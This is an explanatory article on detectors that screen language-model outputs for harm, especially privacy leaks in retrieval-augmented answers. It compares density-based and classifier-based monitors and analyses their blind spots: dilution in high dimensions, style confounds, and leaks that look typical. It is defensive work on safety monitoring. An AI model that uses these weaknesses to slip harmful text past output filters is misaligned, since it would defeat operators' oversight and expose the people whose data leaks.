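# One-class density estimators and discriminative classifiers for detecting harmful outputs

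## What does each kind of detector learn?

People who run language models use both one-class density estimators and discriminative classifiers to screen what the models write. Both give each text a score, and a higher score means the text is more suspicious. A one-class density estimator learns from examples of only one class, usually safe text, and scores how unusual a new text is compared with them. A discriminative classifier learns from examples labelled safe or harmful, and its score measures how much more a new text resembles the harmful examples than the safe ones.

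In retrieval-augmented generation, an assistant looks up passages in a set of files, such as a law firm's, and writes an answer from them. A filter can check each answer before the user sees it. Zafar, Nemecek and colleagues (2026) built filters of this kind for medicine, finance and law in *Privacy Policy Enforcement Guardrails for Data-Sensitive Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. An earlier layer of simple rules catches names, account numbers and other direct identifiers. The filter handles the harder cases, where no single detail identifies a person but the combination might, as in an answer that mentions a 52-year-old woman who works as a litigator in Omaha, has two children and recently filed for custody.

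### From an answer to a vector

A detector takes numbers as input. An encoder, a neural network pretrained on large amounts of text, can supply them by turning the answer into an embedding, a vector that represents the text. Texts with similar meaning or style tend to get nearby vectors. Zafar and colleagues run each answer, together with its question, through three encoders and join the three 1,024-number outputs into one vector of 3,072. The encoders are frozen, meaning that training the detector does not change them. The vector can also come from inside a language model. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, record a model's internal activations at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of its own response.

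Let $x$ be the answer, $z$ its embedding and $s(x)$ the detector's score. The filter flags the answer when $s(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$ chosen by the operator.

### Detectors fitted to safe text

The textbook approach starts with a density $p(z)$, which is high where safe embeddings are common and low where they are rare. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann et al., 2020) defines an anomaly as a point where the density of normal data is at or below some threshold. The usual score is $-\log p(z)$. The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable, and the minus sign gives rare points high scores.

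The simplest density is a single Gaussian, the multivariate bell curve. Fitting it means computing the mean $\mu$ of the safe embeddings and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much they spread in each direction and how the directions vary together. The score is the Mahalanobis distance, the distance from the mean scaled by that spread:

$$s(x) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)}$$

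Suppose embeddings had only two coordinates, uncorrelated, and safe answers had a standard deviation of 10 on the first and 1 on the second. An answer 10 units from the mean along the first coordinate has a Mahalanobis distance of 1. An answer only 3 units from the mean along the second has a distance of 3, so it counts as more unusual. The negative log-density of the Gaussian is half the squared distance plus a constant, so the two scores rank answers identically.

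One bell curve is a poor fit when safe text comes in several kinds. The safe data that Zafar and colleagues collected includes textbook or regulatory prose, case studies and conversational advice, and the mean of three separate clusters may lie in a spot where no safe text exists. A Gaussian mixture model (GMM) adds up $K$ Gaussians with weights $\pi_k$ that sum to one:

$$s(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(z;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k)$$

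Here $\mathcal{N}(z; \mu_k, \Sigma_k)$ is the density of the $k$-th Gaussian at $z$. Zafar and colleagues use eight components, and first compress the 3,072 coordinates to 512 with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance. Some compression is hard to avoid because the safe collections hold between 34,000 and 46,000 records per domain, and eight full covariance matrices in 3,072 dimensions would contain roughly 38 million free parameters. In 512 dimensions they contain about one million.

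A one-class support vector machine (SVM) skips the density. Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues, in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, set out to find a simple region such that a new point from the same distribution falls outside it with at most a chosen probability $\nu$. Their method learns a function that is positive inside the region and negative outside. With the common Gaussian-shaped kernel, the function and the score are:

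$$f(z) = \sum_i \alpha_i \exp\!\left(-\gamma \lVert z - z_i \rVert^2\right) - \rho, \qquad s(x) = -f(z)$$

The $z_i$ are the training embeddings, $\gamma$ controls how quickly a training text's influence fades with distance, and training determines the weights $\alpha_i$ and the offset $\rho$. At $\nu = 0.01$, the value that Zafar and colleagues selected for law, at most about 1% of the training texts can lie outside the boundary. When $\nu$ is small, most of the weights are zero, and only texts on or outside the boundary have nonzero weights.

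The one-class SVM estimates a region, so Zafar and colleagues use the term loosely when they list it among their "density estimators". The formula for $f$ does resemble a density built by placing a small bump on every training text, and at $\nu = 1$, where all the weights are equal, it is exactly that, up to scale and offset. At small $\nu$ the resemblance is weaker, and $f$ is a poor guide to how common a text is deep inside the region. Far from all the training data, every bump vanishes and $f$ approaches $-\rho$, so two very strange answers get nearly the same score. Estimating only a region takes less data, however. Ruff and colleagues point out that estimating a full density amounts to estimating the boundary for every possible threshold at once, while a filter needs only one.

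Perplexity works on the text itself and needs no embedding. A language model assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it. For an answer with tokens $w_1, \dots, w_T$ the score is:

$$s(x) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})\right)$$

A model that gave every token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4. Whether perplexity has anything to do with safety depends on the model's training text. An off-the-shelf model's perplexity measures how ordinary the answer is as writing in general. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) therefore fine-tune a pretrained model (train its weights further) to predict whole safe conversations. They use its average per-token perplexity to measure how far a new conversation differs from the safe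 ones.

### Detectors fitted to both classes

A linear probe is the smallest discriminative classifier in common use. It is a linear classifier trained on the internal activations of a frozen model, and its score is an estimated probability of harm:

$$s(x) = \sigma(w^\top z + b), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Here $z$ is the activation vector. Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which for a label $y$ (1 for harmful, 0 for safe) is $-y\log s(x) - (1-y)\log(1-s(x))$. The loss is large when the probe gives a confident wrong answer. It does not depend on how well the probe describes safe text, so a coordinate that varies widely among safe answers can end up with a weight near zero if it varies just as much among harmful ones.

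A guard model is a language model fine-tuned to classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Feng and colleagues make theirs by attaching a classification layer to a pretrained model and training it on labelled conversations. The score has the probe's form,

$$s(x) = \sigma\!\left(w^\top h_\theta(x) + b\right),$$

except that the network $h_\theta$ that produces the vector now changes along with $w$ and $b$. If the original representation blurs the difference between a custody case in the abstract and one identifiable client, fine-tuning can pull the two apart, whereas a probe has to work with what the frozen model already encodes. Other guard models, such as Llama Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard, generate text that ends in a verdict. The probability that the model gives to the "unsafe" verdict can then stand in for the score.

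Zafar and colleagues propose a filter that doesn't clearly belong to either family. This dual-density detector fits one one-class model to safe text and another to unsafe text, then subtracts one model's score from the other's.

$$\delta(x) = \sigma_u(x) - \sigma_s(x)$$

Here $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_u$ are scores for how well the answer fits the safe and the unsafe collection. A higher score means a more typical answer, the reverse of $s$ above, and neither score is related to the function $\sigma$ in the probe. If both scores are log-densities, $\delta$ is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is the answer's density under unsafe text divided by its density under safe text. If both come from one-class SVMs, $\delta$ only compares two boundary scores. The filter flags the answer when $\delta$ exceeds the threshold. It can also abstain and send the answer to a human when both scores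 are low, on the grounds that the difference between two tail values is mostly estimation noise.

Each half of this detector is a one-class model, but the whole detector needs a collection of texts labeled safe and another labeled unsafe. For comparisons between methods, it therefore belongs with the detectors that use labels for both classes. Zafar and colleagues had to generate their unsafe texts with language models because real privacy breaches are too rare and too sensitive to collect.

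### Why leave the harmful examples out?

That scarcity is the older of two arguments for one-class detection. Ruff and colleagues describe it as normal in the field because anomalies are rare or costly to obtain, labelling them may take an expert, and the few that are found seldom represent everything that could go wrong. A bank has millions of honest transactions and a handful of frauds, and next year's frauds may look different. Ruff and colleagues note that if representative examples of both classes existed, the task would be ordinary binary classification.

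The other argument, made by Chen and colleagues, is that new attacks and new categories of harm keep appearing, so a classifier trained on existing labels may generalise poorly. A score fitted only to safe text is not tuned to any particular category of harm. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) take this argument furthest. They describe listing and blocking known threats as a cat-and-mouse game and propose learning what acceptable prompts look like, then treating any significant departure as a potential threat. This recasts safety as the detection of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are drawn from a different distribution than the training data.

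Both arguments assume that harmful answers look unusual and safe ones don't, which can be wrong in two ways. First, a safe answer looks unusual if its subject is missing from the training collection. Feng and colleagues accept such errors and suggest that developers add these answers to the training data once someone has checked them. Second, a harmful answer can look typical, which is a bigger problem for the law firm. An answer that leaks a client's identity can be entirely typical in tone, subject and purpose, so a score for overall typicality may miss the leak. Ruff and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to an assumption that one-class methods usually leave unstated. The one-class SVM, for instance, implicitly treats anomalies as equally likely to occur anywhere in the space, whereas leaks written in the style of a case file cluster close to safe case files.

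A one-class detector still requires some labelling. Someone has to check that the training texts are safe, because harmful texts among them would shift the boundary to include more texts like them. The approach seems most useful when an operator has plenty of vetted safe text and little idea of what the next harm will be, and less useful when the operator already has thousands of labelled examples of the exact harm. Chen and colleagues, who develop one-class methods, explicitly do not recommend them as standalone replacements for supervised safety systems.

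### Measuring a detector

Once the operator fixes a threshold, two numbers describe the filter. The true-positive rate (TPR, also called recall) is the share of harmful answers that it flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe answers that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, or at best leaves one unchanged, so either number alone means little. Researchers usually fix one and report the other. TPR at 5% FPR is the share of harmful answers caught when the threshold lets the filter flag 5% of safe ones. FPR95 runs the other way: it is the share of safe answers flagged when the threshold catches 95% of harmful ones. Feng and colleagues write the first kind of measure as a two-step recipe. Choose $t_\alpha$ so that

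$$P_{\text{safe}}\!\left(s(x) > t_\alpha\right) = \alpha,$$

then report $P_{\text{harmful}}(s(x) > t_\alpha)$. Their main experiments set $\alpha$ to 1%.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random harmful answer scores above a random safe one, with ties counting half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. As Chen and colleagues note, AUROC and recall at a fixed FPR depend only on how the scores rank the answers, so a Gaussian detector gets the same results whether it uses the Mahalanobis distance, its square or the negative log-density.

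Suppose the law firm tests two filters on the same 20 harmful and 20 safe answers, and each filter ranks the answers from most to least suspicious. Filter A puts 16 harmful answers first, then 10 safe, then the other 4 harmful, then the other 10 safe. Filter B puts 2 safe answers first, then all 20 harmful, then the other 18 safe. Of the 20 × 20 = 400 pairs of one harmful and one safe answer, filter A puts 4 × 10 = 40 in the wrong order, and filter B puts 2 × 20 = 40 in the wrong order.

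| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| TPR at 5% FPR (1 safe answer flagged) | 80% | 0% |
| FPR95 (19 harmful answers caught) | 50% | 10% |

Filters A and B have the same AUROC, but at a 5% false-positive rate A catches most of the harmful answers and B catches none, because B scores two safe answers above every harmful one. Filter B does better on FPR95, because A has to flag half of the safe answers to catch its last few harmful ones. Which filter is better depends on which errors the firm can tolerate. Zafar and colleagues make the same distinction for their own thresholds, with a cautious setting for tools in which false alarms annoy doctors and lawyers, and a stricter one for screening, in which a missed leak matters more.

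Low false-positive rates matter because harmful answers are usually rare. If the assistant wrote 100,000 answers a day and 100 of them leaked something, a filter with 80% TPR at 5% FPR would catch 80 leaks and flag 4,995 safe answers, about 62 false alarms for each real one. At 1% FPR, the ratio would drop to about 12 if the TPR stayed at 80%. These rates also depend on which safe answers were in the test set. A filter that flags 1% of general questions about custody law may flag a much higher share of safe answers that discuss an anonymised case.

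## Why can a detector that models safe text well still miss harmful text?

Even a one-class detector that has learned the distribution of safe text perfectly can miss a leak that differs from safe answers in only a few details, so more safe text won't solve the problem. Two other problems can produce equally poor test results. The detector's density estimates may be wrong, which more data or a better model can fix. Or the training data may contain a style confound, a difference in writing style that predicts the label but isn't itself harmful. A style confound also misleads discriminative classifiers.

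The calculations below use idealised Gaussian data to keep these causes apart. They are illustrations, not measurements on real text.

### A small shift among many directions

Suppose that safe embeddings follow a standard Gaussian in $D$ dimensions, so the coordinates are independent, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Harmful embeddings follow the same distribution except that their first coordinate has mean $\mu$. The first coordinate encodes whether the text is harmful, and the other $D-1$ encode style, topic, length and everything else. *No Free Lunch* (Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen, 2023) analyses anomaly detection with this model.

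Give the one-class detector the exact safe density. Its score then ranks texts by their squared distance from the mean, $z_1^2 + \dots + z_D^2$. For safe text each term has mean 1 and variance 2, so the sum has mean $D$ and variance $2D$. For harmful text the sum has mean $D+\mu^2$ and variance $2D+4\mu^2$. Now pick one harmful and one safe text at random. The difference between their scores has mean $\mu^2$ and variance $4D+4\mu^2$, and it is close to Gaussian when $D$ is large. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

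$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{one-class}} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu^2}{2\sqrt{D+\mu^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(u)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below $u$. A classifier that has learned the direction of the shift scores texts by $z_1$ alone. The difference between a harmful and a safe text then has mean $\mu$ and variance 2, which gives

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{classifier}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

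whatever the number of dimensions. With $\mu = 3$ the results are:

| Dimensions $D$ | One-class detector | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 0.98 |
| 3,072 | 0.53 | 0.98 |

A shift of 3 is large on its own coordinate, where only about one safe text in 740 lies beyond the harmful average, but it barely changes a text's total distance from the mean. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) explains that the density of a high-dimensional Gaussian peaks at the mean, but its samples lie about $\sqrt{D}$ away, where $D$ is the number of dimensions. With 1,000 dimensions, safe texts lie about 31.6 from the mean, give or take 0.7, and harmful texts lie about 31.8 from it. At a 5% false-positive rate, the classifier catches 91% of harmful texts, while the one-class detector catches between 7% and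 8%, barely more than the 5% that random flagging would catch.

Reiss and colleagues prove that, at a fixed false-positive rate, the gap between the true-positive and false-positive rates shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{D}$. The AUROC formula also shows how large a shift has to be to stay detectable. To hold the AUROC at a chosen value $A$, set $q = \Phi^{-1}(A)$ and solve for $\mu$. For large $D$ the answer is

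$$\mu \approx \sqrt{2q}\; D^{1/4}$$

To reach an AUROC of 0.90, a one-class detector needs a shift of about 5.4 in 100 dimensions, 9.2 in 1,000 and 12.1 in 3,072, whereas the classifier needs 1.8 in all of them. The one-class detector's required shift grows only as the fourth root of the number of dimensions, so multiplying the dimensions by 16 doubles it. A one-class detector can therefore still work well in a very large space if harmful text differs enough from safe text.

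A better one-class score wouldn't help detect the small shift. The safe distribution in this model is the same in every direction, so nothing about it singles out the first coordinate. If every direction of shift is equally plausible, no score can beat ranking by distance on average. Doing better requires some knowledge of the harm from outside the safe data. *Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection* (Hoshen, 2023) gives the example of a detector trained on ordinary bird photographs that has to find birds with very long beaks. This would be easy with a representation of beak length alone. But the designer doesn't know in advance that beaks will matter, so the representation also includes species, pose and background, which vary much more than the difference in beaks. Hoshen concludes that a successful detector needs the smallest set of attributes that still includes the relevant one.

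Something similar happens with real data. Reiss and colleagues trained a detector on the medical records of healthy patients and tested whether it could pick out patients with diabetes. Its AUROC rose as they added the four most relevant of eight attributes and fell as they added the other four. They also compared a one-class score, based on distance to the nearest training images, with a linear classifier trained with labelled anomalies, using the same image features for both. On photographs of faces, with features from the DINO network, the one-class score had an AUROC of 0.60 for unfamiliar expressions and the classifier had 0.89. For unfamiliar people, both had 1.00. Evidently, the features contained information about expression but the distances mostly reflected other things, while identity affected the distances enough for the one-class score to detect unfamiliar people.

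The toy model may overstate the problem for text, because $D$ need not be the full length of the vector. Chen and colleagues' detectors score each text only on a small set of features active in safe text, which leaves fewer irrelevant directions. If the discarded features are irrelevant, the AUROC should be closer to the values at the top of the table than to those at the bottom.

### When safe text barely varies in the direction that matters

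Safe text varies more in some directions than in others, and the Mahalanobis distance adjusts for this. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, write its square as

$$\sum_{i=1}^{D} \frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}$$

where $y_i$ is the text's deviation from the mean along the $i$-th principal direction and $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the training data along it. The $\mu$ in the AUROC formula is therefore the raw shift divided by the standard deviation of safe text in that direction. With 1,000 dimensions, a raw shift of 3 where safe text has a standard deviation of 3 gives $\mu = 1$ and an AUROC of 0.51. The same raw shift where the standard deviation is 0.3 gives $\mu = 10$ and an AUROC of 0.93.

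The Mahalanobis distance scales each direction by its variance, so a style direction with high variance adds the same amount of noise to the score as one with low variance. Style variation therefore makes harmful text harder to detect when it spans many directions. Under plain Euclidean distance, by contrast, the few directions with the most variance dominate the score.

Experiments with images suggest that directions in which features vary little can be more useful for detection than those in which they vary most. Kamoi and Kobayashi tested whether they could detect photographs of house numbers using the features of a network trained to recognise ten kinds of object. The nine directions of greatest variance held about 70% of the total variance and gave an AUROC of 0.88. The other 503 directions alone gave 0.94, the same as all 512 together.

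Rippel, Mertens and Merhof (2020), in *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features*, looked for defects in photographs of industrial products. Removing the lowest-variance directions, which together held 1% of the variance, lowered the AUROC from 0.967 to 0.934 at the network's best layer. Keeping only those directions gave 0.961.

This makes principal component analysis (PCA) risky as a first step, because it keeps the directions of greatest variance, which may not include the one along which harmful text differs from safe text. Suppose a step in the Gaussian model compresses 3,072 dimensions to 512, as PCA does in the filters of Zafar and colleagues. If the step keeps the harm direction, the one-class AUROC rises from 0.53 to 0.58, because the step has removed noise. If the step discards that direction, the AUROC falls to 0.50. A classifier trained on the compressed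 vectors would also score 0.50, because they no longer contain the information that separates harmful text from safe text.

### Density depends on the coordinates

A density measures probability per unit of volume, so it changes when the coordinates change. Suppose the lengths of safe answers have a median of 200 words and the natural logarithm of length is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. A 50-word answer then has about four times the density of a 400-word answer if length is measured in words, but about half the density if the logarithm of length is used. A detector that flags low density would rank the 400-word answer as more suspicious in the first case and the 50-word answer as more suspicious in the second, although both scales contain the same information.

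Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, build a general argument on this fact. They start from a principle: given unlimited data and a perfect model, whether something counts as an anomaly should not depend on which of two equivalent descriptions the detector uses. Classification satisfies the principle, because relabelling the axes moves the ideal boundary without changing which items lie on which side. Density scoring violates it. If an invertible map $f$ turns the old coordinates $z$ into new ones, then

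$$p_{\text{new}}(f(z)) = \frac{p(z)}{\left|\det J_f(z)\right|}$$

where $J_f$ is the matrix of partial derivatives of $f$, and its determinant measures how much $f$ stretches space around $z$. Density falls where $f$ spreads points apart and rises where it pulls them together.

With one coordinate, replacing each value by its percentile makes the density equal to 1 everywhere, so no point is less likely than any other. Le Lan and Dinh then go further and produce any density they like. Let $g(z)$ be a continuous positive function that never falls below some positive number. Leave the first $D-1$ coordinates alone and replace the last with

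$$f_D(z) = \int_0^{z_D} \frac{p(z_1, \dots, z_{D-1}, t)}{g(z_1, \dots, z_{D-1}, t)}\, dt$$

The derivative of $f_D$ with respect to $z_D$ is $p/g$, which is also the Jacobian determinant of the whole map. The new density is therefore $p \div (p/g) = g$. Making $g$ small on a group of normal points can make a perfect density model flag exactly those points. Requiring the data to keep a familiar distribution, such as a standard Gaussian, doesn't prevent this. In two or more dimensions, Le Lan and Dinh construct a map that leaves the overall distribution unchanged but swaps the densities of one chosen normal point and one chosen outlier.

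In their most concrete example, which needs no strange map, nearly all pixels in a generated image are shades of black, about one in a thousand is white, and about one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. The white pixels stand out to a viewer. But the shades of black fill a region of colour space a thousand times larger than the white region, so black and white have the same density. The dark grey has a tenth of that density. A perfect density model therefore flags the grey pixels, which look almost black, and passes the white ones.

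The argument proves that bad coordinates exist, but not that any particular encoder produces them, and Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that people rarely design input features to defeat density methods. Their proofs also require continuous inputs with positive density everywhere. Embeddings are continuous, but a language model assigns probabilities to discrete tokens, and an invertible relabelling leaves those probabilities unchanged. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to perplexity, although perplexity still depends on the choice of tokenizer.

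One could also reject the principle and argue that choosing an encoder already requires knowledge about what matters. Hoshen sees representation learning in roughly this way, as an attempt to make rare values correspond to meaningful differences. That seems a fair defence of using embeddings, but it means accepting the main point, that the detector's success depends on the encoder as well as on the quality of the density estimate.

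Ordinary processing choices can greatly affect detection. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports that the usual Mahalanobis detector systematically accepts out-of-distribution images whose feature vectors are short, and that scaling every vector to the same length improves detection. Scaling discards the vectors' original lengths, so it is not one of the invertible maps in the theorem, but the result shows that an image's score can change when only its representation changes.

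### Comparing two densities

Dilution and the dependence on coordinates both arise from scoring with the safe density alone. Scoring with the likelihood ratio of harmful to safe text avoids both. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a detector that flags every text whose likelihood ratio exceeds a threshold $t$ catches at least as many harmful texts as any other detector with the same false-positive rate.

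The proof is short. Let $p_s$ and $p_u$ be the true densities of safe and unsafe text, let $A$ be the set of texts that the ratio rule flags, and let $B$ be the set that some other rule flags. The quantity $p_u - t\,p_s$ is positive inside $A$ and zero or negative outside it, so its total over $A$ is at least its total over $B$:

$$\text{TPR}_A - t\,\text{FPR}_A \;\ge\; \text{TPR}_B - t\,\text{FPR}_B$$

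If $B$ has no more false positives than $A$, it cannot have more true positives either. Since this holds at every threshold, the ratio also gives the highest possible AUROC.

In the Gaussian model the logarithm of the ratio is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z\rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z - \mu e_1\rVert^2 = \mu z_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\mu^2$$

where $e_1$ is the unit vector along the first coordinate. The irrelevant coordinates contribute equally to both densities and cancel, so the ratio ranks texts exactly as the ideal classifier does. A dual-density detector therefore has no ceiling in principle. With the right densities its AUROC would be 0.98 at any $D$. A change of coordinates does no harm either, as Le Lan and Dinh point out, because it divides both densities by the same factor.

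Flagging text that has low density under a model of safe text amounts to ranking text by the ratio of harmful to safe density while assuming that harmful text has the same density everywhere. This assumption depends on the coordinates used, since a distribution that is uniform over word count is not uniform over the logarithm of word count. A dual-density detector instead estimates the density of harmful text from unsafe examples.

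### What estimation costs

The lemma assumes the true densities are known, but a working detector has only estimates. It may use the wrong model, such as a single Gaussian for text that comes in clusters. It may compare scores that aren't densities, as when both of its models are one-class SVMs. Its embeddings may have lost the relevant detail, in which case even the exact ratio can only do as well as those embeddings allow. It may also have too few examples.

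The Gaussian model shows the cost of too few examples. Suppose that the detector's designer knows the covariance but has to estimate the two means from $n$ safe and $n$ harmful texts. The log-ratio is then a weighted sum of the coordinates, and the weights are the differences between the two estimated means. The first weight should be $\mu$ and the others should be zero, but each carries an error with variance $2/n$. Those errors add noise from every irrelevant coordinate, and the AUROC becomes

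$$\text{AUROC} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu^2}{\sqrt{2\left(\mu^2 + 2D/n\right)}}\right)$$

With $D = 1{,}000$ and $\mu = 3$, this gives 0.67 for 10 examples per class, 0.88 for 100 and 0.97 for 1,000. A one-class detector that models the safe density perfectly scores 0.56 in the same setting, so even 10 harmful examples help more here than unlimited safe text. This assumes that the harmful examples show the same kind of harm as the test set.

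A real dual-density detector would perform worse than these figures suggest, because it must also estimate the spread of each class. The covariance matrix that describes this spread has 500,500 distinct entries in 1,000 dimensions. Rippel and colleagues note that the usual estimate of this matrix is unstable unless the examples greatly outnumber the dimensions. They also note that with fewer examples than dimensions, the estimate has no inverse, which the Mahalanobis distance requires. They use shrinkage, which blends the estimate with a simpler matrix that has the same variance in every direction.

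Estimation error can make a threshold badly wrong even when the detector ranks examples well. Rippel and colleagues used the fitted Gaussian to set a threshold that should have flagged about 0.3% of normal images. With one of their smaller networks, it flagged 99.8% of them, although the same features had an AUROC of 0.925. After they added altered copies of the images to the training sets, the rate dropped to 13.5%, still about 45 times the target. An operator who wants a particular false-positive rate is safer setting the threshold on safe texts that the detector has not trained on.

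Classifiers also have estimation error. When both classes share a covariance matrix, the dual-density detector above is the same as linear discriminant analysis, a standard classification method, and a linear probe trained on 100 texts per class would also have noisy weights. More data of the same kind keeps improving results when the problem is estimation error, but it would not improve the one-class figure of 0.56, because that calculation already assumes perfect knowledge of safe text.

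### When style predicts the label

Now suppose each text has two coordinates, one for style and one for the harmful signal, with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 on both. Safe training texts centre on (0, 0) and unsafe ones on (6, 2). The unsafe texts contain more of the signal, but they differ from the safe ones three times as much in style. In the law firm's case, the safe texts might read like a textbook and the unsafe ones like notes on a client.

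The best classifier for these two groups weights each coordinate in proportion to the difference between the group means, so it gives style three times the weight of the signal. It separates the groups almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.9999. Borderline-safe text is safe text written in the style of the unsafe class and centred on (6, 0). The classifier's AUROC for unsafe against borderline-safe text is only 0.67, whereas the signal alone would give 0.92. At a threshold halfway between the two training groups, the classifier flags more than 99% of the borderline-safe texts.

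The score is the true likelihood ratio for the two training groups, so by the Neyman–Pearson lemma no detector could do better on text from those groups. A dual-density detector with perfect densities gives the same ranking and therefore the same 0.67. For either detector, more examples from the same two groups would only give more precise estimates of the same weights. A one-class detector fitted to the safe group does worse, at about 0.59, because it mostly measures distance in style.

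Adding borderline-safe texts to the safe training class changes all of the results. The AUROCs below are for distinguishing unsafe from borderline-safe text and assume perfect knowledge of the training distributions.

| Detector | Without borderline-safe training text | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal classifier or dual-density detector | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| One-class detector | 0.59 | 0.82 |

The one-class detector gains almost as much as the classifier, even though it uses no unsafe examples. When a density detector fails on a test like this and then recovers after such a change, its failure is poor evidence against density estimation. Zafar and colleagues found this kind of confound in their privacy data and added borderline-safe training text as part of their remedy.

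The remedy only covers differences that someone has thought to match. If the borderline-safe texts matched the unsafe ones in tone but were always shorter, a classifier could separate them by length instead of harmfulness, and a test set made the same way would not reveal this.

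## Did a density detector for privacy leaks learn the leak or the writing style?

The first detector that Zafar and colleagues tested had learned mostly writing style. It separated leaks from ordinary safe answers almost perfectly, but it did much worse on borderline-safe answers, which resemble leaks in style but contain none. A later version did far better, using a different estimator and training data with 4,000 borderline-safe texts added per domain. It is less clear whether that version recognises leaks or just responds to any personal details.

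### How ordinary details identify a person

Age, occupation and home town are quasi-identifiers, details that each fit many people but in combination may fit only one. The answer about the litigator in Omaha can serve as an example, with made-up rates. If a city has 500,000 residents, of whom one in 150 is a woman aged 52 and one in 500 is a litigator, about seven residents fit both descriptions, assuming the two are independent. If one in four of those has two children and one in 50 has recently filed for custody, the expected number falls to about 0.03, so anyone who does fit the whole description is almost certainly the only one.

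The researcher Latanya Sweeney identified the medical records of William Weld, then governor of Massachusetts, using only his ZIP code, date of birth and gender. *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2019) estimates a 77% chance that the match was correct, because another man might have shared all three details. Knowing that he had five children would have raised the chance to 99.8%.

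Masking names does little to prevent identification, especially now that language models can search the web. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 synthetic interviews from public information about real people and asked models to identify the speakers. They then masked the named entities in a sample of the interviews whose speakers the models could identify. At least one model still identified the speaker in 85.3% of them.

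### The training data

Zafar and colleagues took their safe texts from public question-and-answer collections, with 46,412 texts in medicine, 42,405 in finance and 34,065 in law. The online forum Money Stack Exchange supplied 80% of the finance texts, and another forum, Law Stack Exchange, supplied 74% of the legal ones.

Three open-weight language models (Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3-medium) wrote the unsafe texts. Each prompt asked for two to four quasi-identifiers from a list of eight classes. Every domain's list included age, occupation, location, affiliation and family, plus three more classes, such as medical condition, income band or type of legal matter. The prompts also varied how the answer referred to the person, where the details appeared and how openly the answer stated them. In some texts the model had to paraphrase a detail instead of naming it. An automatic check then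 rejected any text with a name, an account number or another direct identifier. This left 47,916 unsafe texts in medicine and 58,500 each in finance and law.

This variety was meant to keep any single stylistic shortcut from dominating the unsafe class. The two classes still differed, though, because the unsafe texts tended to discuss a particular patient, client or case, while much of the safe text explained a subject in general terms.

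### Two densities and an option to abstain

Zafar and colleagues join the embeddings from the three frozen encoders, Qwen3-Embedding, BGE-M3 and E5-large, because they expect a single encoder to miss some of the phrasing, meaning or register. The first version of their dual-density detector uses PCA to compress the joined vector from 3,072 dimensions to 512, then fits one GMM to the safe texts and another to the unsafe texts.

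They added the unsafe model to the approach of Ganguly and colleagues, which uses only a safe model. At the default threshold of zero, the detector flags any answer that fits the unsafe model better than the safe one.

The detector abstains when an answer scores below a cut-off under both models. Zafar and colleagues set the two cut-offs once for each detector, using a 5th-percentile rule on ordinary held-out text, and kept them for every other test. Their main accuracy figures exclude abstentions.

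### The borderline-safe test

The GMM detector looked ready to use on ordinary held-out text, with an AUROC of 0.995 in medicine, 0.984 in finance and 0.946 in law. The borderline-safe test keeps the same unsafe texts but replaces the safe ones with 1,000 new texts per domain, written by Phi-3. These are split about evenly among five subtypes that imitate features of the unsafe class without describing an identifiable person. The table gives the share of each subtype that the GMM detector wrongly flagged at its default threshold.

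| Borderline-safe subtype | Medicine | Finance | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case report stripped of personal details | 97.5% | 93.5% | 80.8% |
| Statement about a population, such as adults aged 50 to 70 | 89.5% | 91.9% | 92.6% |
| Quotation from public guidelines | 87.0% | 58.3% | 72.8% |
| General advice addressed to "you" | 88.4% | 72.3% | 74.2% |
| Sympathetic reply that redirects the user | 66.7% | 70.8% | 68.0% |

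AUROC fell to 0.725 in medicine, 0.722 in finance and 0.792 in law. To catch 95% of the leaks, the detector would have had to flag 74% to 85% of the borderline-safe texts.

Zafar and colleagues conclude that the detector had learned the style professionals use to discuss a client or patient. The results by subtype suggest that this is only part of the explanation. Population statements, such as one about adults aged 50 to 70, and quotations from public guidelines don't refer to any one patient, yet the medical detector flagged almost nine in ten of each. In law, the detector flagged population statements more often than case reports.

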